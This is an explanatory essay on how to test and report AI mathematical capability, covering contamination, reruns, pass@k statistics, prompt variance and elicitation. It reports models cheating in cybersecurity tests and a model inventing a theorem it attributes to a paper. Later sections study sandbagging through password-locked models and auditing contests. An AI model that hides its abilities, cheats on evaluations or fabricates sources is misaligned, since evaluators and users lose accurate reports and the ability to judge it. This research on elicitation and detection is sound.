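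Contamination was worst on a problem whose exact answer had never been online. Richard Schwartz had published a proof that a Möbius band made from a strip of paper one unit wide must be longer than √3 units. For First Proof, he set a variant with different rules for bending the strip, so that his theorem wouldn't apply directly. Three systems passed, all by adapting his published proof. ProofCouncil's answer followed parts of his paper line by line and reused its labels without citing it. Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, but that the problem might take years without it. The three passes are therefore good evidence that a model can find and adapt a related proof, but poor evidence that it could have invented the method.

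Many answers also looked more complete than they were. On Problem 4, ChatGPT deduced the result from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, the problem's author. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the problem itself. A tester who accepted every answer that looked finished would have counted this one as a success. ProofCouncil's attempt at the same problem cost $951 and also failed, but its answer was clearly labeled as a partial result.

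First Proof is stronger in how it checked solutions than in how it chose problems. The organisers had tried the candidate problems on several models in April and discarded one because a model immediately reduced it to a published result. None of those models had solved any of the ten remaining problems, so the set may have been harder than a typical sample of research questions. Jenne and colleagues avoided this kind of selection by sampling at random, and they reported every outcome, including 75 conjectures with no proposed solution. But they had no experts to grade the solutions that were proposed.

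### Solving nine problems again

Another way to test a success is to rerun it with a simpler system. In May 2026, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues reported in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* that their best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Lean checked the proofs. According to The Decoder, two of the nine problems had been open for 56 years.

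The best agent, as Adamczewski describes it, keeps a collection of proof sketches, which are Lean files that may still have gaps. Copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro modify the sketches and can pass a gap to AlphaProof, a specialised system that searches for Lean proofs. The search ends when a sketch has no gaps left and passes validation.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried a basic agent that only alternates between writing a proof and checking it in Lean. It too solved all nine problems, so none of the proofs required the elaborate search, but it cost more than that search on the hardest problems.

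It is much less clear how the basic agent would have done on the full list of 353 problems. Someone rerunning a solved problem knows that a proof exists and that a similar system can find it, so they can keep paying until it turns up. On an open problem, nobody knows when to stop. Suppose the best agent had spent $300 on each of the 353 problems. Its nine solutions would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 each. If the basic agent then spent $500 on each of those nine problems, its solutions would seem far cheaper, even though it was less efficient.

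A rerun limited to problems the first system solved can also miss a second system's strengths. If the basic agent could solve twelve of the 353 problems, including these nine, it would still score nine out of nine, and the other three would remain unknown. Testing it on the whole list can find such problems. For instance, Adamczewski's simpler agents resolved about 30% of the 492 sequence conjectures, whereas the elaborate agent had proved only 9%. Differences between the models may explain much of that gap.

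Later results from *h1* have the same limitation. On five Erdős problems that DeepMind's system had already solved, one long attempt with h1 cost less per success, on average, than three attempts with the basic agent using the same model. But h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol settled only eight of 236 problems listed as open. The five reruns fairly compare costs on solvable problems, but they don't indicate how often h1 would solve a new one.

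When testers send a single prompt after a successful session, they are retrying a problem already known to be solvable. If the prompt works, the session may have been unnecessary for that theorem. To find out whether sessions are generally unnecessary, testers would also need to try single prompts on the theorems that sessions failed to prove.

### A protocol for the next reproduction

A clean test of whether a single prompt can replace a session would need six things:

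1. **The same model.** Use the exact version from the session, with the same tools and settings. If the company has retired it, the test is of a different model and the report should make that clear.
2. **No web access.** If the session used published papers, put the same papers in an offline folder. Otherwise the new runs have less background material as well as less guidance. Leave out anything that someone wrote after finding the proof.
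3. **A bare statement fixed in advance.** Copy the question from the paper that posed it and ask for a proof or a disproof. The session may have shown which constant to aim for or which assumption to add, and the prompt should contain neither. Deposit a dated copy of it before the first run.
4. **A stated number of runs and budget.** Start each run in a new conversation and set a limit on its computation. Decide beforehand what to do after a server error.
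5. **Blind or formal checking.** Give the new proofs to experts together with the session's proof and some flawed ones, without labels. Alternatively, require a Lean proof of a statement that experts have approved.
6. **Full reporting.** Publish every run with its cost, including runs that return nothing.

The experts' approval in the fifth step matters because Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement it is given. The researchers behind h1 found a short disproof of a formal version of the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem that mathematicians accept as proved. The formal version lacked an assumption, so the disproof was valid but had no bearing on the real theorem.

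Running the model repeatedly would often be cheap. ChatGPT's entry to First Proof cost about $12 per problem, so twenty runs at that price would cost about $240. Most of the effort would go into reading the results, since twenty runs could require forty referee reports if two experts read each proof. Testers could reduce this work by having an AI reviewer reject obviously bad answers first, but they should also give experts a random sample of the rejected proofs, in case the AI rejected correct ones.

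### A ladder of hints

If every run from the bare statement fails, the tester can add hints in small steps to find how much help the model needs. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy instead removed hints from a prompt that already worked. A tester who writes all the prompts before the first run and tries every one can't adjust the hints in response to the results.

The proof about Nesterov's method would make a suitable ladder. Each prompt below includes the hints from the rows above, and the success counts are invented:

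| Step | What the prompt adds | Successes in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does the path settle on one point? Prove or disprove it. | 0 |
| 1 | It does settle on one point. | 0 |
| 2 | Consider two possible limit points. | 4 |
| 3 | Use the energy $E_z$. | 7 |
| 4 | Subtract the energies of the two points. | 17 |
| 5 | An outline of the complete proof | 19 |

With these results, success begins at step 2, which is close to the hint in Lee's prompt. The largest increase comes at step 4, so the subtraction would be the session's most valuable discovery for this model. The zeros at the first two steps don't rule out a small chance of success there.

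The last step gives the model the complete outline and tests whether it can carry out the plan. If it fails, the person in the session probably contributed more than ideas, perhaps by correcting errors in the details. If it succeeds at this step but not at any earlier one, most of the discovery came from the session, even though the prompt contains no finished proof.

The order of the hints affects the result. The advice to subtract the energies is of little use until the model has the right energy, so it could look much less valuable if given earlier, at step 3. A hint can also steer the model away from a different proof that it would have found alone. The tester should accept any correct proof at any step, and try a second ladder of hints if the model sometimes takes another approach when given only the statement.

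For this theorem, the test would have to use the October 2025 version of GPT-5 Pro. Later models may have seen the published proof in training, and could then succeed at step 0 without discovering anything.

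## How should capability be measured when results depend on the path?

Twenty runs of one prompt give a rough success rate for that prompt. They don't show how the model would do with different wording, or how useful its answers are to someone who can't tell a correct proof from a wrong one. Two reports about the same model can therefore give very different figures and both be correct.

### Estimating a success rate from a few runs

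One success in eleven runs, as on Naskręcki's problem, suggests a 9% chance of success per attempt. To estimate the chance of at least one success in five attempts, one could put 1/11 into the formula for pass@k, which gives $1-(10/11)^5$, or 38%. On average this method gives figures that are too low. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) uses a better estimator for $n$ runs with $c$ successes:

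$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of groups of $k$ runs that contain only failures. Eleven runs form 462 groups of five, and 252 of those leave out the one success, so the estimate is 1 − 252/462, or 45%. Any five runs picked without looking at the results are a fair sample of five attempts, so averaging over all the groups introduces no bias.

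The simpler formula gives estimates that are too low on average, as a test with only two runs shows. If a model succeeds half the time, two attempts include a success 75% of the time. The tester sees no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two successes a quarter of the time. For these three results, the simpler formula gives estimates of 0%, 75% and 100%, which average 62.5% when weighted by how often each result occurs. The better estimator gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which average 75% with the same weights.

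The estimator needs at least $k$ runs. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimator exists with fewer. This is because the average of any estimate based on $n$ runs is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $n$, whereas $1-(1-p)^k$ has degree $k$. The runs must also be independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that apply the estimator to the test cases of a single program, as if each test case were a separate attempt.

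An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth. For Naskręcki's problem, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 0.2% to 41%. If the true rate were at the lower limit, eleven runs would include at least one success only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper limit, they would include at most one success only 2.5% of the time. The same limits put the chance of at least one success in five attempts between 1% and 93%, so the estimate of 45% is almost useless on its own.

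Other methods give somewhat different intervals for the same result:

| Method | 95% interval for 1 success in 11 runs |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −8% to 26% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.2% to 41% |
| Wilson | 1.6% to 38% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 2% to 38% |

AI testers usually use the normal approximation, but here its interval includes impossible negative rates. When every run fails, the interval has zero width, as if the rate were known to be exactly zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions. They recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval over the exact one, which tends to be wider than necessary.

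The problem also affects leading benchmarks. On MathArena, a platform that regularly tests models on new mathematics problems, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.5% on 57 questions from recent research papers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 91.7% to 101.3% for this score. Wilson's method would give about 88% to 99%.

### Variation within and between paths

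These intervals apply only to the path that the tester used. Let $Y$ be 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $p$ be the success rate of a path chosen at random from some set of reasonable ones. Elicitation variance then splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}_{\text{within paths}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p)}_{\text{between paths}}$$

Suppose two prompts are equally likely and have success rates of 0.1 and 0.5. The variance within paths is the average of 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.5, which is 0.17. The average success rate is 0.3, and each prompt's rate differs from it by 0.2, so the variance between paths is 0.2², or 0.04. The total variance is 0.21.

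A tester who runs only the weaker prompt 1,000 times will get about 100 successes and an interval from roughly 8% to 12%. This narrow interval excludes the average rate of 30% and gives no sign that the other prompt works five times as often. More runs of the same prompt would narrow the interval further but fix neither problem.

To measure both parts, the tester must use several prompts and run at least some of them more than once. In the example, two runs of the same prompt give different results 34% of the time, and two runs with separately chosen prompts differ 42% of the time. Halving these figures gives 0.17 for the part within paths and 0.21 for the total, which leaves 0.04 for the part between paths.

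If a tester draws $V$ prompts at random and runs each one $R$ times, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{V}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{VR}$$

Twenty runs of one prompt give an average with a typical error of 22 percentage points, because repeating a prompt does not reduce the variance between prompts, which is 0.04. Ten prompts with two runs each reduce the error to 11 points. Twenty prompts with one run each reduce it by only one more point, and the tester can no longer separate variation between prompts from variation between runs of the same prompt.

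Someone who just wants a proof can also benefit from changing the prompt between attempts. In this example, a user who picks one of the two prompts at random and sends it five times gets at least one success 69% of the time. Picking again at random before each attempt raises this to 83%, because the user is less likely to use the worse prompt every time.

### How large is each part?

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested how wording affects benchmark results by adding typos, stray quotation marks and other changes that left the meaning of the questions intact. For most of the open-weight models, about half of the variance in correctness came from differences between versions of the same question. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the share was more than a quarter. A single type of change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. But *Brittlebench*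 ran each version only once, so the variance shares include ordinary run-to-run variation and are upper limits on the effect of wording.

Wording mattered much less in a test reported in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026). Scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, and prompt effects made up only 2.7% of the uncertainty in the average score. The two results are compatible because Messing's prompts were alternative wordings without deliberate typos, and a share of the uncertainty in an average isn't comparable with a share of the variance in single answers.

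How much the prompt matters also depends on what is measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in how original the models' ideas were, but only 4% of the variance in how many they produced. None of these tests used research proofs, so the prompt's share of the variance for a new theorem is unknown.

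Researchers also disagree about whether to repeat runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the noise from run to run usually exceeded the noise from the choice of questions. On a set of 164 programming problems, two models' scores have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if each model answers each question once and the results aren't matched question by question. Matching the results and averaging over many runs reduces this to 2–4 points. In Messing's MMLU test, though, sending every question three times wasted most of the budget.

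The difference probably comes from the tasks. A model tends to repeat its answer to a multiple-choice question, but a long chain of reasoning can take a different path each time. Matching also cancels much of the effect of question difficulty, so run-to-run noise makes up a larger share of the remaining variance. Messing recommends a small pilot study that varies everything, so that testers can see where the variance comes from before spending the rest of the budget.

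A claim about one theorem is simpler in this respect. As Wang points out, someone who cares only about particular problems doesn't need to allow for the choice of questions. The whole budget can go toward prompts, repeated runs, and checking the results.

Checking can be a large source of error. When Messing had three AI judges rate the safety of chatbot answers, differences involving the judges made up 73% of the variance. AI judges can also disagree about proofs. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47% both after human review and with GPT-5.4 as the only judge. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the only judge, the same proofs scored 66%, an overestimate that running Claude more times would not have corrected.

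### Comparing reporting rules

The same runs can produce very different headline figures, depending on how testers count them:

| Rule | Question it answers | What a reader can't see |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | What did the model do on one try? | How much was luck, and how much depended on the wording |
| Average over several prompts | What can a typical user expect? | The best prompt, and how widely the prompts differ |
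| Any success in $k$ attempts | Is there a correct answer among $k$? | How many wrong answers came with it |
| Success against cost | What does a given budget buy? | Unpaid human work, and later price changes |
| Union of all known runs | Has any run ever solved it? | How many runs it took, and with which tools |

Repeated runs on FrontierMath show how far these figures can diverge. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 29% of 290 problems in a single run and 46% at least once across 32 runs. Adding 95 runs by other models and set-ups raised the total to 57%. Newer models score much higher, but the gaps between the three figures are still informative.

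The 29% is the best guide for someone who plans to ask GPT-5 once. The 46% shows what it could reach in 32 runs if the user could recognise the right answers. If GPT-5 had a 29% chance of solving each problem on every run, it would have solved nearly all of them in 32 runs, so the problems must have varied greatly in difficulty. On the problems it solved at least once, GPT-5 succeeded in about 63% of runs. The 57% combines results from several systems, and includes 14 problems solved only by ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the collection with web search.

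Two attempts at a problem may differ in their setup as well as by chance. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in the hardest tier in each of two runs. Four problems were solved both times, so the combined total was eight, or 17%, which Epoch AI calls a pass@2 score. But one run used ChatGPT's web app with web search, and the other used Epoch AI's own scaffold. Some of the gain may therefore come from the change in setup.

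Plotting success against cost can reveal differences that a ranking hides. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) report in *MathArena* that GPT-5 averaged 91.3% and Grok 4 Fast 90.6% on four school and university competitions in 2025. The error margins were about 2.5 points, so the difference in accuracy could easily be chance, but GPT-5 cost $4.83 per competition and Grok 4 Fast cost $0.18.

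Comparing benchmarks also requires knowing the rule used to calculate each score. GPT-5.5 averaged 84% on MathArena's June 2026 questions from research papers, which ask only for a final answer. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a set of research problems in theoretical computer science, requires proofs, and GPT-5.5 proved only 18% of its results. That score was lower even though *TCSAlgBench* counts a success in any of five runs, which is normally more generous than averaging. The problems also differ, so we can't tell from these scores how much harder it is to give a proof than an answer.

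### When nobody can pick out the right answer

A user who can't recognise a correct answer gets less out of $k$ attempts than pass@k suggests. The chance that the user ends up with a correct answer is

$$\text{pass@}k \times s$$

where $s$ is the probability of choosing a correct answer when there is at least one. For formal proofs checked in Lean, $s$ is practically 1. If the user chooses at random, the product is just the success rate of a single attempt, and the other $k-1$ attempts add nothing.

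One MathArena question asks what fraction of the points in a certain kind of network must be removed, at most, to eliminate all cycles. The correct answer is 3/7. Dekoninck and colleagues report that various models gave this answer in 10.4% of attempts and 2/5 in the rest. At that rate, twenty independent attempts would include the right answer 89% of the time, but a majority vote among them would choose it about one time in a million. Even the attempts that answered 3/7 didn't contain a valid proof that it is always enough, so the success rate for proofs was zero.

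Models can do some of the selection themselves. For the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Balunovic and colleagues had each model write 32 proofs and judge them in a knockout tournament. People graded only the winner. GPT-5 had the highest score, at 38%. After looking at some of the losing proofs, one grader guessed that scores would have been below 10% without this step. If so, most of the result depended on selection. Testers who use this method should report both the score of the selected answer and the compute used to produce all the candidates.

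### The same prompt for every model, or the best prompt for each?

Grok 4 first scored poorly on that olympiad test, partly because many of its answers gave a conclusion without an argument. Its developer, xAI, suggested a short prompt that the company had used in training, which raised the score from 12% to 21%, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*. A score of 21% would move Grok 4 from fifth to third among the six models in Balunovic and colleagues' table, ahead of o3 at 17% and o4-mini at 14%.

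The new ranking isn't a fair comparison of the models, since only Grok 4 got a second prompt. The developers of o3 might have improved its score too. All the extra points came from partial credit, and no single answer from Grok 4 earned more than 3 of the 7 points for a problem.

The main argument for one simple prompt is that every model gets the same instructions, nobody can slip in part of a solution, and outsiders can repeat the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* follows this approach, with one published prompt for every problem and a limit of a million tokens.

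A fixed prompt also prevents testers from mistaking luck for good wording. Suppose ten prompts each have a 30% chance of success on each of 50 problems. The best of the ten will score about 40% on average, so a developer who reports only that score will overstate the prompt's success rate by about ten points. On new problems, the winning prompt would score about 30%.

But identical rules can still favour some models. MathArena at first allowed every model 20 calls to its programming tool on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. DeepSeek-v3.2 repeatedly came close to the limit, and its score rose from 25% to 50% when Dekoninck and colleagues allowed 200 calls. The limit had affected closed models less because they planned around it better. A familiar phrase in the prompt can also lower a model's score. Gemini 3 Flash did much better after the researchers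 deleted "think step by step", which had somehow made it stop reasoning too early.

Tuning the prompts and scaffold gives a better idea of what a determined user can get from a model, because such a user isn't bound by a benchmark's rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32% in MathArena's olympiad test. Lin Yang, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported the equivalent of 83% from the same public model using only better prompts and a scaffold. Epoch AI thought the result plausible but hadn't checked it in depth, and MathArena's graders hadn't marked those proofs. Still, the 51-point gap is far larger than the differences that usually decide a ranking, and it would matter to a mathematician choosing a tool or a developer deciding whether a model has crossed a safety threshold.

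It makes sense to publish each model's results with both a common prompt and a prompt tuned for that model. The common prompt lets readers compare models, and the tuned result shows how much that comparison may underestimate each one. To make the tuned results comparable too, testers can give every developer the same tuning budget and practice problems, then test the final prompts on problems that nobody has used for tuning. If the test is a single theorem, testers can't hold back other problems, but they can still choose the best prompt, stop changing it, and count only the runs made after that.

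MathArena has partly adopted this compromise. Since August 2026 it has run each model in the programming scaffold that suits it, without internet access. The choice of scaffold made little difference in its checks. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for instance, scored between 40% and 43% in three scaffolds. But MathArena still doesn't test sessions in which a person responds to the model, so its scores don't measure how much a mathematician could achieve with the same model over three days.

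### What every capability claim should state

Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found none that separated the effect of prompt wording from other sources of variation. Readers can make a rough judgement themselves if a report contains enough detail. The table lists the minimum, using Epoch AI's October 2025 test of GPT-5 as an example:

| Fact to state | Epoch AI's test of GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort; a bug had prevented the intended high setting |
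| Problems and how testers chose them | All 290 private problems in FrontierMath's first three tiers |
| Prompts and hints | One standard set-up for every problem, without hints |
| Human input after the start | None |
| Tools and web access | Python, no web search |
| Budget per attempt | A million tokens |
| Number of runs, including failures | 32 runs, all counted |
| Checking and selection | Automatic check of the final answer; no proof required |
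| Result per attempt and for $k$ attempts | 29% for one, 46% for 32 |
| Uncertainty | No interval; no test of other prompts |
| Total cost | Not stated |
| Possible contamination | OpenAI, GPT-5's developer, has access to some of the problems |

The settings belong in the list because they can change a score without anyone noticing. Epoch AI found its bug only after the runs. Dekoninck and colleagues found that some providers of OpenAI's open-weight models always used medium reasoning effort, regardless of what was requested. The problem set also needs a version number. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of FrontierMath's problems, so scores from before and after that date aren't directly comparable.

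A few sentences are enough to report the result for a single theorem. An invented report might read: "We wrote four prompts before anyone had a proof and ran each one ten times on the October version of the model, with Python but no web access. Each run could use 200,000 tokens, and nobody intervened. The prompts produced 0, 0, 1 and 2 proofs that passed Lean. All 40 runs together cost $80." A reader can work out that the model succeeded in 7.5% of runs, at about $27 per proof, and can see that ten runs per prompt are too few to show whether the fourth prompt was really better than the others.

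## Can failed attempts show that a model lacks an ability?

If all 40 runs in that invented report had failed, the model might still have been able to prove the theorem. The failures would show only that those four prompts, with those tools and that budget, rarely or never work. One correct proof is enough to show that a path to it exists, but showing that the model can't prove the theorem would require trying every reasonable path, which nobody can do.

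*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to typical examples of a task, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt gets it to do so. A reasonable prompt can't supply the ability itself. For example, a tester checking whether a model can translate French words may ask it to imitate a professional translator but may not paste in a French–English dictionary. One reasonable prompt that works is enough to show that the model possesses the capability, but failed attempts can't show that it lacks it, because there may be a better prompt that nobody has found.

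A success also has to be genuine, because counting runs in which the model cheated as successes would overstate what it can do. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 cybersecurity test runs at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

Developers and governments still have to make decisions based on failures. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold needs safeguards even during development. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such company frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. A tester who mistakes poor elicitation for inability could let a company release a dangerous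 model with too few safeguards.

### The rule of three

As in the formula for pass@k, $n$ independent runs all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate $p$ that the failures don't rule out at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is $-\ln 0.05$, rounded, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 100 failures the limit is about 3%, because a model with a 3% success rate would fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time. If people then use the same prompt a million times, the model could succeed as many as 30,000 times.

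| Failures in a row | Highest success rate not ruled out | Successes this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 140,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Establishing a low upper limit on a model's success rate is expensive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of about $10 for a long attempt at a cybersecurity task. At that price, 30,000 attempts would cost about $300,000 and test only one path on one task.

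Failed attempts can put an upper bound on a model's success rate only for the prompt and setup tested, and another prompt might work 90% of the time. If every run stops at a token limit before the model can finish, more runs with the same limit will also fail.

### Forecasting rare outputs

Testers can sometimes predict rare outputs without waiting for one to occur. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, measuring the probability that the model would give a particular harmful answer to each one. They could usually calculate this probability without sampling, by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so they could measure even a one-in-a-million chance.

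They then looked at how the highest probability grows with the number of requests. Let $Q(n)$ be the value that the probability reaches for only one request in $n$. Their method assumes that $-\log Q(n)$ follows a power law in $n$, fits this law to the ten highest probabilities in the test, and extends it to larger numbers of requests.

For example, suppose the most effective request among 100 has a $10^{-6}$ chance of producing the harmful answer, and the most effective among 1,000 has a $10^{-4}$ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in requests, the highest chance will be about 1 in 460 among 10,000 requests and 1 in 60 among 100,000.

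Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 requests. For dangerous information, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes and models in that test. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is.

The method assumes that later requests resemble the ones in the test, which would not hold if someone studied the model's refusals and rewrote the request each time. The method is also harder to apply to proofs. A theorem has many correct proofs, each with many possible wordings, so a tester would have to estimate each prompt's success rate by sampling. If every sample fails, the tester has nothing to extrapolate from.

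### Hiding an ability on purpose

A failed attempt is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when the test is more likely to reveal that ability if the model has it. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have an ability or lack it. If the tester's methods would reveal the ability 80% of the time when it is there, a failure lowers the probability that the model has it from 50% to 17%. If they would reveal it only 20% of the time, a failure lowers the probability only to 44%.

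Greenblatt and colleagues tested elicitation methods on models whose abilities they already knew. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. To measure how much of the ability each method recovered, they compared the results with the model's performance when given the password.

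The researchers mainly used fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving mathematics problems, one good worked solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Training on examples from one area of mathematics also recovered performance in the others. But when the worked solutions came from a weaker model and were often wrong, fine-tuning recovered only part of the ability, however many examples the researchers used.

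Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no worked solutions. It recovered most of the hidden ability to write programs and explain errors in code. It worked less well in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a model so weak that there were hardly any correct answers to reward.

An open theorem presents both difficulties, because nobody has a correct proof to use as an example and the model may never produce one. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable for abilities that exceed those of the people providing the examples. Among dangerous abilities, these may be the most important to detect.

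More recent results show that the best method depends on how the ability is hidden. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared several methods on two versions of the open-weight model Mistral, one of them trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave some copies a password lock. They made others "circuit-broken", meaning that training had disrupted the internal activity behind the good answers. The table gives accuracy after each method:

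| Method | Password, base | Password, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
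| The researchers' own change to the weights | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

A tester who used only fine-tuning would have missed much of the ability behind the passwords, and one who used only worked examples would have missed more than half of the recoverable ability in the circuit-broken base model. Greenblatt and colleagues' good results with fine-tuning therefore don't justify relying on it alone. They also didn't design their locks to resist clever prompting, so their experiments don't show whether prompts would have worked as well.

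### Poor elicitation or deliberate underperformance?

A low score can result from poor elicitation, such as a bad prompt, too small a budget or the wrong tools. It can also result from sandbagging, where a model conceals what it can do. Better prompts usually fix poor elicitation, but they may not help with sandbagging. If a model underperforms whenever a prompt looks like a test, fifty carefully written test prompts may all fail for that reason.

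*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to see whether testers could recognise sandbagging. One team made five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tasks. The other three were harmless, but the team gave some of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to arouse suspicion. A second team had 160 hours of work to identify the sandbagging models from their answers, their internal activity and their response to different prompts.

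The testers classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly accused all three harmless ones. Their prompts, which ranged from worked examples to Bible verses, caused much of the trouble. Many of them raised the scores of harmless models as much as those of sandbagging models, and different models responded to different prompts.

The testers were then given another 80 hours and allowed to train the models. Training on a single correct answer from the test exposed the sandbagging model they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly. They ran out of time to try this on the other sandbagging model's task, which required tools. When the researchers tried it afterwards, that model's score rose by about 35 points.

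That model's password raised its score by only 13 points, so the training must have both removed the sandbagging and improved the model. Harmless models sometimes improved too, by 10 points in one case. A higher score after training therefore isn't proof of sandbagging, or even of an ability the model already had. If one example is enough to produce a dangerous ability, it hardly matters for a safety decision whether the model was hiding the ability or learned it quickly.

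Taylor and colleagues recommend such training as a precaution for now, but they note that their models may have been unusually easy to unlock. A model that underperforms because of its own goals might resist training in ways that a password-locked model doesn't.

### Scores that are still rising

Another common reason for failure is that the run ended too early. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than testers usually allow. When the context grew too long, a summary replaced the earlier turns. The average gains varied greatly between benchmarks:

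| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | New limit, in tokens | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

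The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because the researchers used only 12 problems. The scoring was also generous on every benchmark. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run and got credit for its best one, and in half the runs it was told whether each answer was correct. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer from the runs without this feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. This scoring is reasonable for cybersecurity, where an attacker can see whether an attack has worked, but less so for an informal proof.

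In AISI's cybersecurity tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability* also estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models have an 80% success rate on tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they have the same success rate on 14-hour tasks. According to AISI, a score that is still rising when the test stops is only a lower bound on the model's ability. Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold therefore requires the whole curve of performance against compute, like the one OpenAI published for the unit distance problem.

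A flat curve is better evidence of inability than a single low score, but it isn't proof. McFadyen and colleagues point out that the scaffold may be what stops a score from rising, and that a different one might raise it further. Evaluators may also set a low token limit on purpose. In a separate report, AISI explains that without its limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates would be too high to calculate how long a task the models can handle. The limit makes models easier to compare, but scores under it understate what each one can do.

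### What testers should do before reporting a failure

Guidelines from METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, divide failures into three types. Spurious failures have an easy, general fix, as when a bug cuts off the instructions or the model refuses on ethical grounds. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, have no obvious fix. Trade-offs are failures that testers could easily fix for one task, but only by making the model worse at others. For instance, a model that checks every step may avoid errors on a short task but run out of tokens on a long one.

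Testers should first improve their prompts and tools on practice tasks. During the real test, they should either fix each spurious failure and rerun the task, or count the failure as a success. They may not keep adjusting the set-up to overcome real failures, because they could fit it to the test. METR also wants them to read every run that fell short of the best score, explain why it failed, and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, another team would then try to improve it.

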